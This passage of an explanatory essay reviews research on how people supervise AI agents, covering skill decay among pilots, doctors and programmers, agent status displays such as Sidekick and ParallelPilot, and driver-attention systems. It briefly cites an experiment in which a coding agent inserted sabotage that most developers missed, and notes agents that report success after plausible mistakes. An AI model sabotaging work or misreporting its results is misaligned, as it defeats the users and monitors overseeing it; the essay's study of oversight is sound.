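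The pilots could still fly well by hand. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, turned off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they strayed off course in only one of 48 assignments and off altitude in five. Casner and colleagues call the weaknesses "rustiness" and note that Ebbatson and colleagues found much the same in 2010 when comparing airline pilots' manual handling with their recent flying experience.

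The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to fly without the computer that follows a programmed route and find their way by radio beacons, which none of them had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they still knew how to use the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of the flight. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Seven misplaced the point where a pilot must give up a landing by two nautical miles or more, and six didn't fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no errors of this kind.

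The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the system that warns of such failures. When the altimeter in front of them lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. But only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. They had noticed the problem but were slow to work out what it meant. An agent's user could likewise notice that a booking looked odd but not open her mail to find out why.

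Casner and colleagues hadn't tested these pilots earlier in their careers and had no comparison group that flew without automation. Their results therefore show which skills were weak, but not how much automation had weakened them. Some of the failures in the test would also be hard for anyone to handle, and pilots who said they sometimes practised interpreting puzzling instrument readings did no better at it than the others.

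About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and about 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (a correlation of 0.76).

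Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they let their minds wander. That is plausible, but some pilots may just be more distractible and do worse when tested without having lost any skill. Sixteen pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right. If the suggestion is right, the user with the report could lose her skills too, because she got an agent so that she could think about something else.

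How fast a skill fades is less clear. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of skills with a physical component, drew on 1,344 results from 457 reports because earlier reviews had relied on few studies, most of them with short gaps in practice. In one earlier review, the average loss grew from almost nothing right after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. A loss that large would put an average performer in about the bottom 8% of newly trained people. Performance declined less on physical tasks than on mental ones, as it did among the pilots. These figures are for people who had stopped practicing completely, so someone who still plans her own holidays would presumably lose less.

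### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI causes skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived.

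The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A Norwegian trial later found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian figures count patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes along each row of the table are comparable.

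| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The middle column gives reason to doubt that lost skill explains the whole Polish result. If the doctors had only become worse at searching unaided, they should have found at least as many adenomas with AI as they used to find without it. They found fewer, though that difference could be due to chance. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and the centres' examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible confounder. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study had no data on how long doctors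 spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the software, which is closer to complacency. They also argue, to rule out other trends, that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time, but this is an equally good reason to doubt that their skills decayed.

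Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the effect disappears once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose, since the software hadn't helped them. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

An October 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues with a similar result. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study covered one centre, and its team included developers of the AI software. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for reasons other than the AI.

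*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a published exchange of letters, which seems accurate. So far, there is better evidence that doctors search less carefully while they are used to AI help than that they forget how to search.

### Programmers who never learn the skill

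The evidence on learning is stronger because it comes from randomized experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

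The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, though 4.15 points is closer to 15% of 27.) The AI group also wasn't significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

The average conceals large differences in how people used the assistant, which Shen and Tamkin identified from screen recordings.

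| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

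Nobody assigned people to these groups, and some have only two or three members. People who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. Still, the fourth row most closely matches how people use a personal agent, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because users don't even have to come up with questions.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a reply to a study, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people who hand over a task learn less from it but disputes the conclusions drawn from this. Half the study's AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code, and the others were about 25% faster. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then. Goedecke's best argument is that someone who learns less from each task but completes more of them may learn more overall. If a programmer learned 75% as much per task, a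 third more tasks would make up the difference.

This might work for a programmer who spends the saved time on more programming. But the user with the report spends it on the report. She may become a better writer, but she gets no extra practice at planning trips.

A later experiment measured both how much students learned and how quickly they forgot it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave computer science students three short tasks in the language C, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, and analysed results from 55 students. Those with ChatGPT wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69%, but recalled less when questioned immediately afterwards (41% against 53%). Two days later the recall scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups had forgotten about equally little, so the ChatGPT users' lower scores came from learning less in the first place.

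AI help doesn't always weaken skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with polyp-detection software later performed better colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors. The software marks possible polyps and leaves the trainee to examine them, while an assistant that writes code leaves the programmer much less to do, which may explain the difference.

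### Finished work that its owner doesn't know

An experienced person can also finish a task with an agent and know little about the result. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody had told the students there would be questions afterwards.

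Agent users built better pages in less time but understood them less. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular part was for. The researchers did not find the same deficit on questions about how the page would change if the code did. People who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less. In both groups, students who knew more about web programming before the experiment tended to understand more. With the agent, however, novices produced pages as accurate as those of experts, so the finished pages did not show which students understood them.

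The students answered most of these questions from memory. When they later had to add features without the agent, with their code in front of them, agent users did slightly better than the others. Their advantage came from starting with a better page, and once the researchers adjusted for that, they did worse than the others. Even so, they could do useful work on code they barely remembered. People who have lost track of the work can catch up more easily than they can learn a missing skill, provided they have something to read and time to read it.

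*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which 77% of people who had used AI without restriction failed at later maintenance work without it, compared with 39% of those who had used AI in a more structured way. Developers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that when they work with AI, they more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do. They also said they switch between tasks more and step through code with a debugger less, but find and fix bugs about as often as before. The survey recorded their impressions and did not measure their work.

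### What supervising an errand requires

The skills that a personal agent's user needs to keep depend on what she still has to do. She no longer needs to remember how the railway site works or where to find the hotel's cancellation terms. If she forgets, she will be slower when the agent is unavailable, but she can still supervise it. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin consider debugging, reading code and understanding concepts much more important for programmers overseeing AI than remembering the exact form of a command.

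The ability to judge the result is harder to do without. The user has to recognise that a train arriving ten minutes before the meeting is too late, or that a draft reply promises something her company can't deliver. People learn this mostly by doing the work and making mistakes. In the experiment with silent programming faults, the few advanced programmers did far better than the few beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so practice at supervising doesn't seem to replace knowledge of the work.

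This is also the kind of skill the pilots had trouble with. They could still steer, but they struggled to keep track of a plan and to work out why two readings disagreed, and a supervisor has to do both. The comparison is limited because a business trip is much simpler than a 747 approach, and ordinary life gives people practice with dates, prices and trains. Nobody has tested how well people judge an itinerary after a year of leaving their travel to an agent. Researchers could plant errors in some itineraries and compare these people with others who still book for themselves.

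The user's knowledge of what she wants should last longest. Even if the agent books her hotels, she will still sleep in them and find out which ones are noisy. But people often discover what they want while comparing options, as with the participant who had second thoughts about an agent's choice of bin bags. Some wishes also depend on facts that change. If the agent answers most of her mail for a year, she will still want to look after important clients, but her idea of which clients are important may be out of date.

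### Is it reasonable to let skills go?

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe what happened there as "skill reallocation". They mean that doctors practise less of what a reliable tool does for them and attend to other parts of the job, such as examining areas the camera can easily miss. They compare this to calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if nobody preserves the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong. Goedecke argues similarly that companies pay programmers for working software, not for what they learn while writing it.

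Some argue that people who can't do the work can't supervise it. In an example from the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may lose the ability to sense when someone has strategically left out a clause. *The oversight paradox* argues that once overseers can't do the job unaided, oversight "stops being a safeguard and becomes a signature". Mitchell and colleagues also consider solid knowledge of the work necessary for taking over when automation fails, and warn that people who use agents from the start may never gain it.

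This claim is too strong as a general rule, because people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. A traveller who has never used a booking site can see that a room is for the wrong night. The claim does hold when only a practitioner would recognise the fault, as with the missing clause. The calculator is also a poor comparison for today's agents, which can make plausible mistakes and then report that everything went well.

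The *Oversight paradox* article also argues that better AI increases the risk, because people lose their skills faster as systems take over more of the work. Their oversight may well get worse, but that doesn't necessarily mean more errors get through. The number of uncaught errors is the number the agent makes multiplied by the share its user misses. Programmers in the silent-fault experiment missed 61%. If they lost all their skill and missed every error, uncaught errors would rise by a factor of about 1.6 (1/0.61). An agent that made 39% fewer errors would offset that increase, and one that made a tenth as many would leave an unskilled user with far fewer uncaught errors than a skilled user has now.

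This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so it is too optimistic if the remaining errors are the serious ones. It also leaves out the times when the agent isn't available. It does suggest that letting a skill go can be reasonable when the agent is improving quickly and its errors are easy to fix, as with misfiled mail, though doing so makes less sense for contracts.

Van de Sande and colleagues and the World Economic Forum article both call for regular practice without AI, so the two sides are closer than they sound. Their advice is meant for professionals, whose employers could require this practice. Nobody will require the user to book her own train twice a year, and she has little reason to do it unprompted. She can still draw on the trips she planned before she had an agent, but her younger colleague has no such experience. Bainbridge foresaw this problem for the second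 generation of plant operators.

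## Status displays for an agent running in the background

The user can't apply what she knows about trains and hotels to a panel hidden behind her report. One remedy is to show some sign of the agent's progress where she can see it while she writes. In terms of the SEEV model, a status display makes changes more salient and takes less effort to check, because she no longer has to open the panel.

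In the simple model of how often to look, if a status display cuts each look from 20 seconds to two, the supervisor should look every two minutes instead of every six, and the total time lost to looks and errors falls from 6.3 minutes an hour to two. But this assumes that a two-second glance reveals every error.

### The edge of attention

Weiser and Brown (1995), researchers at Xerox PARC, used the term "calm technology" for technology that informs people without constantly demanding their attention. They distinguished the centre of attention from its periphery, which is whatever people are attuned to without explicitly attending to it. For example, a driver thinking about the road and a passenger still notices at once if the engine makes an odd noise.

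Weiser and Brown's main example was the Dangling String, a work by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. An eight-foot plastic string hung from a small motor on the ceiling, and each bit of data passing through a nearby network cable made the motor twitch. When the network was busy, the string whirled noisily, so people in the surrounding offices could tell without getting up. Weiser and Brown thought on-screen displays of network traffic worked less well because their symbols need interpretation and "do not peripheralize well".

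Weiser and Brown also wanted people to decide for themselves when something becomes the centre of their attention. A colleague can glance through an office window and walk on, but someone standing beside an open cubicle has to be greeted. An approval request is more like the visitor at the cubicle, because it needs a response. In their revised essay, *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996), they expected many computers to share each person's attention, which is roughly the situation of someone supervising several agents.

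An agent makes no unusual sound when it books the wrong night, and a string that moved with its activity would show only that it was busy. Before a display can signal trouble, software has to determine that something is wrong.

### How Sidekick judges an agent's progress

*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for people who do other work while an agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A second model reports the agent's status in a small window that stays on top of the user's other windows. The window shows a one-sentence summary of what the agent is doing, a thumbnail of the agent's screen, and a colour.

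Sidekick chooses the colour by comparing screenshots from before and after each action. A model that can read images checks whether the result fits the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. Most of the errors it counts are actions that changed nothing on the screen or led away from the goal.

Sidekick counts consecutive errors. The window is green while things go well, yellow after more than three errors in a row, orange after more than six, and red after more than eight. At red, Sidekick pauses the agent until the user steps in. The researchers chose these thresholds from the errors they saw while developing the prototype.

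The agent therefore pauses only after nine failed actions in a row. This lets it recover from a misplaced click without interrupting the user, and the pause protects even a user who never looks at the window.

When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick summarises what it did, in speech or text, and replays the matching screenshots with the agent's clicks marked. The agent stays paused during the replay. If the user then keeps watching, Sidekick reads out the agent's reasoning and adds clicking and typing sounds, which serve as a kind of engine noise.

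### Doing sums while an agent fills a spreadsheet

Chang and colleagues tested Sidekick with 30 people, whose average age was under 23. Their main task was arithmetic, such as adding and subtracting two-digit numbers. Meanwhile, an agent copied scores from a reference table into three spreadsheet columns of 16 entries each. The researchers had told the agent to put two random errors into each column after filling it.

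A correct arithmetic answer earned one point and a wrong one lost one point. A correct spreadsheet entry earned three points, a wrong one lost 12, and a blank scored nothing. The researchers chose the 12-point penalty through pilot studies, in which people overlooked the errors when the penalty was smaller and were reluctant to use the agent when it was larger.

Each participant did eight sessions of eight minutes. In the first and last, they did both tasks alone. In the other six, they had the agent's help and used each of three displays twice, in varying order. One was an ordinary chat window with the agent's messages. Another added a small window with short text summaries, whose colour never changed. The third added Sidekick to the chat.

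| | Total score | Spreadsheet score | Arithmetic score | Spreadsheet errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 115 | – | – | – |
| Agent with chat | 148 | 79 | 69 | 2.5 |
| Agent with chat and text window | 139 | 69 | 70 | 2.3 |
| Agent with chat and Sidekick | 162 | 98 | 64 | 1.3 |

(The arithmetic scores are the totals minus the spreadsheet scores.)

With Sidekick, people left about half as many errors as with chat alone, even though they didn't check on the agent more. They switched tasks about 12 or 13 times a session whichever display they used, and their average visit to the agent was no longer with Sidekick than with the other displays.

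The result for the total score is less clear. Sidekick scored well above the text window, but its lead over plain chat was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The size of that lead also depends on the scoring, since about 14 of the roughly 20 points that Sidekick added to the spreadsheet score came from avoiding the 12-point penalties for errors. With smaller penalties, that gain would have been much smaller.

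Chang and colleagues found no significant effect on arithmetic, the primary task, so there is no good evidence that Sidekick disturbed it. But the arithmetic average was about five points lower with Sidekick than with the other displays, and a study of this size could miss a modest drop in performance. One participant preferred plain chat because Sidekick had "too many things going on".

People rated their workload at 64 out of 100 when working alone and between 53 and 56 with the agent. The display made no significant difference to these ratings. Delegating the spreadsheet saved effort, but one participant pointed out that checking on the agent became a task of its own.

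### Why the text window didn't beat plain chat

The text window was always in view and summarized what the agent was doing, but people scored no better with it than with chat alone. They scored higher than when working without an agent, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the window gave only a weak signal. People had to read the text to find out whether anything was wrong, and some couldn't read and calculate at the same time. The constant colour may also have falsely reassured them. One participant said it "made it seem everything was fine".

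The scores are consistent with false reassurance. People left about as many errors with the text window as with chat, but the scoring rules imply that they had about four fewer correct entries. This would happen if they left a stuck agent alone for longer, so more cells stayed empty. The difference could also be due to chance.

A text window might suit someone writing a report even less. Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist (2026) note in *Souffleur* that theory predicts two tasks interfere most when they use the same mental resources, for example when both involve words. Shortening the text may not help. In their experiment, a short game interrupted 48 people's voice conversations with an AI. Those who saw a few topic headlines resumed no faster or more accurately than those who saw a full transcript. The experiment could detect only large differences, though, and nobody had another task during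 the conversation itself.

Wolter and colleagues cite research showing that people miss colour changes at the edge of their vision, where they would notice movement. The participants in the Sidekick experiment worked on a single laptop screen, so the window was always close to their sums. Someone who kept the window on a second monitor might miss a change from green to yellow.

### When the window stays green

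Sidekick's colour depends on runs of failed actions, so a single wrong entry between correct ones would not change the colour. The two planted errors in each column may often have been too few to turn the window yellow. The agent was also following instructions when it made these errors, so they could have matched its subgoal. Participants may have caught many of them through the thumbnail, the summaries or the replay. Chang and colleagues tested these features together, so it isn't clear which reduced the errors.

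Still, 21 of the 30 participants said the colours helped them see the agent's state and step in. The agent probably got stuck often enough on its own for the colours to be useful. Sidekick seems well suited to that kind of failure, which is also common. Agents that kept running without making progress were the most frequent complaint in the forum posts that Mittal and colleagues collected.

The coloured status window would do little about the hotel booking in Leeds. The agent opens the booking site, selects Monday, pays and receives a confirmation. Every screenshot fits its subgoal, so the window would probably stay green throughout. If the colours had been right on other afternoons, she might take the green as a reason not to check. The model judging the screenshots would need access to the client's second email to do better.

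The experiment also made checking easier than it usually is. Participants could compare any entry with the reference table, and one entry in eight was deliberately wrong. They saw their scores after every session, whereas nobody tells our user which errors she missed. They also switched tasks about every 40 seconds, and eight minutes of this can't show whether people would still glance at a window that had been green for three hours. The researchers chose a simple spreadsheet task because the agents they had could not do harder work reliably.

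A window can also stay green because its information is out of date. Without something like the age of the last signal, a user can't tell an agent that is doing well from one that has stopped reporting. The example dashboard in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents report their state, shows how long ago each agent last sent a signal and marks the last known task of an unreachable agent as stale. It also puts agents that need attention at the top of the list and gives every colour a text label.

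### Noticing a problem and being able to fix it

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a status display on people who run several coding agents at once. The tool helps a developer divide up the work, keeps a log of what each agent does, and shows a card for each task on a dashboard. When an agent has a question about a task, that task's card turns yellow and blinks.

Sixteen developers worked on one set of six programming tasks with the tool and another set without it, for up to 20 minutes each. They finished 5.7 tasks on average with it and 4.2 without. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well they noticed agents that had finished or needed them at 3.6 without the tool and 6.2 with it. Their rating of how well their interventions redirected the agents barely changed, from 3.9 to 4.1, and their sense of control didn't improve significantly either. Nine of the 16 said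 the tool made no difference to how easily they could verify the agents' work.

Some participants said that switching between agents had made them work out what each one was doing, which kept the details fresh in their minds. They did this less with the dashboard, and one described it as "giving up my internal representation". This resembles the shift from active to passive processing that Endsley and Kiris blamed for the out-of-the-loop problem. A display may therefore help people notice that an agent needs them but leave them understanding its work less well.

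Long and colleagues drew this evidence from ratings and interviews and did not measure how accurately participants verified the code. They also tested the tool as a whole, so its planning features may account for much of the gain in finished tasks.

Even an explicit warning may not stop users from accepting malicious code. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage that their coding agent inserted into their work. When a monitor warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

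Long and colleagues recommend a short path from the status display to the evidence behind it. If the user clicked on "hotel booked, Monday night", the display could open the email that the agent took the date from. She would still have to remember the later email, but she would at least be looking at her mail.

### Sidecar and the temptation to leave

After their interviews about short waits, Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's own chat, to give people something useful to do while the agent works. Sidecar follows the run and lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified, along with ideas the user might explore. The user can ask it questions or draft the next instruction there, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work.

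The researchers abandoned two earlier ideas. Suggestions that appeared only during a wait drew too much attention, so the researchers made the panel permanent and changed only the text inside it. They also tried using a model to predict the length of each wait, but its predictions were inaccurate and usually overestimated the wait. A progress bar for an agent may be similarly hard to build, because the agent can change its plan or go back a step at any time.

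Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos, and the other half built small web applications. A typical wait lasted a little over a minute.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent away from the agent's tab | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which people left the tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
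| "My attention drifted away from the task" (median, 1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| "I felt involved in what the AI was doing" (median, 1–7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

People stayed engaged with the agent and felt more involved, but found the work more demanding. Some of the extra effort went into thinking about the task, which they welcomed. The rest went into working out what the suggestions meant and how they related to what the agent was doing, especially when the suggestions were about actions several steps ahead.

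The evidence that they supervised better is weaker. They rated their understanding of the agent, and their awareness of choices they hadn't asked for, only slightly higher, and the differences weren't statistically significant. In interviews, however, six participants described discovering unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One realised partway through that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and was able to intervene. Five participants said they were engaged partly because the display was new to them, so the effect might fade with longer use.

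Sidecar also has a different purpose from Sidekick. It keeps people's attention on the agent's task, but the user with the report delegated her trip so that she could think about something else. The useful part for her would be the list of choices she never specified. An entry such as "using the date in the client's first email" would show her the agent's assumption before the free cancellation period ended, but only if the software recognised that assumption as a choice.

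### Short visits to a long task

In *Calm Agent*, Jin and colleagues propose that an agent's task keep running whether or not its window is open, and that the user be able to return to it briefly in one of three ways without rereading the conversation.

The three modes are called Delegate, Adjust and Check. In Delegate, the user states or revises a goal in words, such as "the meeting has moved to Wednesday." In Adjust, she uses a ready-made control, such as a button that cancels the room. In Check, she reads the current state without giving an instruction. All three use one stored record of the task, which contains its goal, constraints, current state, available actions and history. If the agent has a question for her, the question stays attached to that record until she answers.

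Jin and colleagues also say that a button should do the same thing on every visit, since someone who returns for five seconds won't notice the change. When the agent can't establish the current state, they say the display should show that uncertainty instead of the last known value.

The Orvlet prototype shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds without activity, and pointing at it opens a card with more detail and controls. A question from the agent also appears at the edge of the screen, but doesn't take over the keyboard while the user is typing.

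*Calm Agent* is a position paper with a prototype, and Jin and colleagues report no user trial. Nobody has yet shown that people notice a faded label in time or understand a task better after opening its card. The paper's examples are also easy to display: background music, a countdown, a software project's star count, and a comparison of two share prices. Each fits into a few words, and a user can hear if the music is wrong. "Hotel booked" would fit on a label for the Leeds trip, but the card would also need the night, the email that the date came from, and the cancellation deadline, and the user would have to open it before six.

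## Making the user engage

The user can ignore a label at the edge of the screen until later. Forced engagement makes her do something attentive before the agent proceeds or while it works. The mildest designs require only a sign that she is present, such as pressing a button. Others require her to look at something, and the strictest require a judgment, such as working out which email a hotel booking depends on. An approval request is supposed to require a judgment, but a user who approves it without reading it has shown only that she is present.

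### Proving that someone is there

Trains have long used a simple vigilance device to make the driver respond. It signals at intervals and brakes the train if the driver doesn't press a button or pedal in time. This protects passengers if the driver collapses, but it is less reliable as a test of attention because pressing a button at a familiar signal can become a reflex.

Carmakers face the same problem with partial automation, which steers and keeps a set speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, followed 14 drivers for a month to see how they responded to reminders to pay attention. They drove a Tesla Model 3 and had never used such a system before (*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024).

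Tesla's Autopilot used a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for a short time, the car flashed a light and displayed a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. A driver who didn't respond got increasingly urgent alarms, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The 14 drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%.

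The drivers had learned the timing of the reminders. In the seconds around each one, they looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than they had at first. They also let go of the wheel sooner after an alert stopped. About half of the alerts were false alarms, since the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

The group had only fourteen drivers, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. IIHS also notes that the effect on safety is hard to measure, because a short lapse is less dangerous than a long one. But the drivers clearly learned to answer the reminders, while their attention to the road got worse.

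The institute's other study followed 29 drivers of a Volvo whose automation required them to keep their hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than off. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, which drove after Volvo updated its reminders, didn't get worse, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. They also drove more on highways than the first group, so the update may not explain the difference. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study of Volvo's system, in which the likelihood that a driver would seem disengaged more than doubled over a month of use.

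### Tesla's recall and Ford's cameras

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, reached a similar conclusion about Autopilot from crash records. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) analyzes 956 crashes. Investigators excluded about half, for example because there was too little data or the other vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. At least 13 fatal crashes apparently involved foreseeable misuse by the driver.

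NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention, while the ease and scope of the automation encouraged them to trust it. Its analysis shows that many drivers met the system's demands, or got around them, without watching the road. The analysis doesn't compare Autopilot with ordinary driving, so it can't show which is safer.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings in their software. Four months later the regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and notes that part of the fix was optional and easy to reverse. By then the cars also used a cabin camera to monitor drivers. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when testers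 covered the camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

Nearly all the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) have the update, according to figures Tesla submitted in January 2026 for NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Yet drivers still seem to fall asleep. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Krishnamoorthi asked whether the regulator had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera blocked or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat. Videos posted online can't show how common this is, and some may be staged.

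A camera that watches the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a sensor that measures force on the wheel, but it can still miss distraction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) investigated two fatal crashes from 2024 in which Fords hit stationary vehicles. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a hands-free system with a camera that monitors where the driver is looking. Neither driver braked or steered before impact. NTSB found that the system missed some glances away from the road and couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in line with it.

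NTSB reports that before one of the crashes, in San Antonio, the car twice alerted the driver to look back at the road, 29 seconds and eight seconds before impact. Both were early-stage alerts, so the camera had probably detected the driver looking at the road in between. The driver recalled no alerts and told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The same thing could happen with an agent. The "watch mode" in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, requires the user to supervise it on certain sites. Software could easily check that she has the right window open, and with a camera it could check that she is looking at it. But neither check would make her open her email, where the correct date is.

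### Thinking before seeing the answer

Medicine and aviation use designs that require a person to make a judgment, such as a "diagnostic time-out" in which a doctor must pause before settling on a diagnosis. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiment with AI advice and analyses results from 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a lower-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour.

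A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the scored questions. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it. The three designs did about equally well, so the table combines them. The effect size, d, is the difference between the forcing designs and the immediate suggestions, in standard deviations.

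| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced thinking | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% | 0.66 |
| AI wrong: removed the one the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% | 0.36 |
| AI wrong: got the whole substitution right | 18% | 3% | 9% | 0.37 |
| All questions: chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% | 0.03 |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of people who chose the right ingredient despite bad advice. Nearly half of the people made to think still followed the advice, and as a group they did much worse than people who had never seen it.

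Forced thinking made no difference to accuracy over all the questions. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages imply that people's accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which roughly cancelled the gain on the others. That fall may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing the user to think about every decision by a reliable agent, say one that errs once in 50, would be worthwhile only if catching an error did more than ten times as much good as spoiling a correct decision did harm. That might be true when the agent books a non-refundable room, but not when it archives a newsletter.

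Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, both halves chose the right ingredient more often with forced thinking. The rate rose from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy demanding thought more, and from 9% to 26% among the rest. But only the first half improved significantly on the whole substitution, from 2% to 11%, while the other half went from 3% to 6%.

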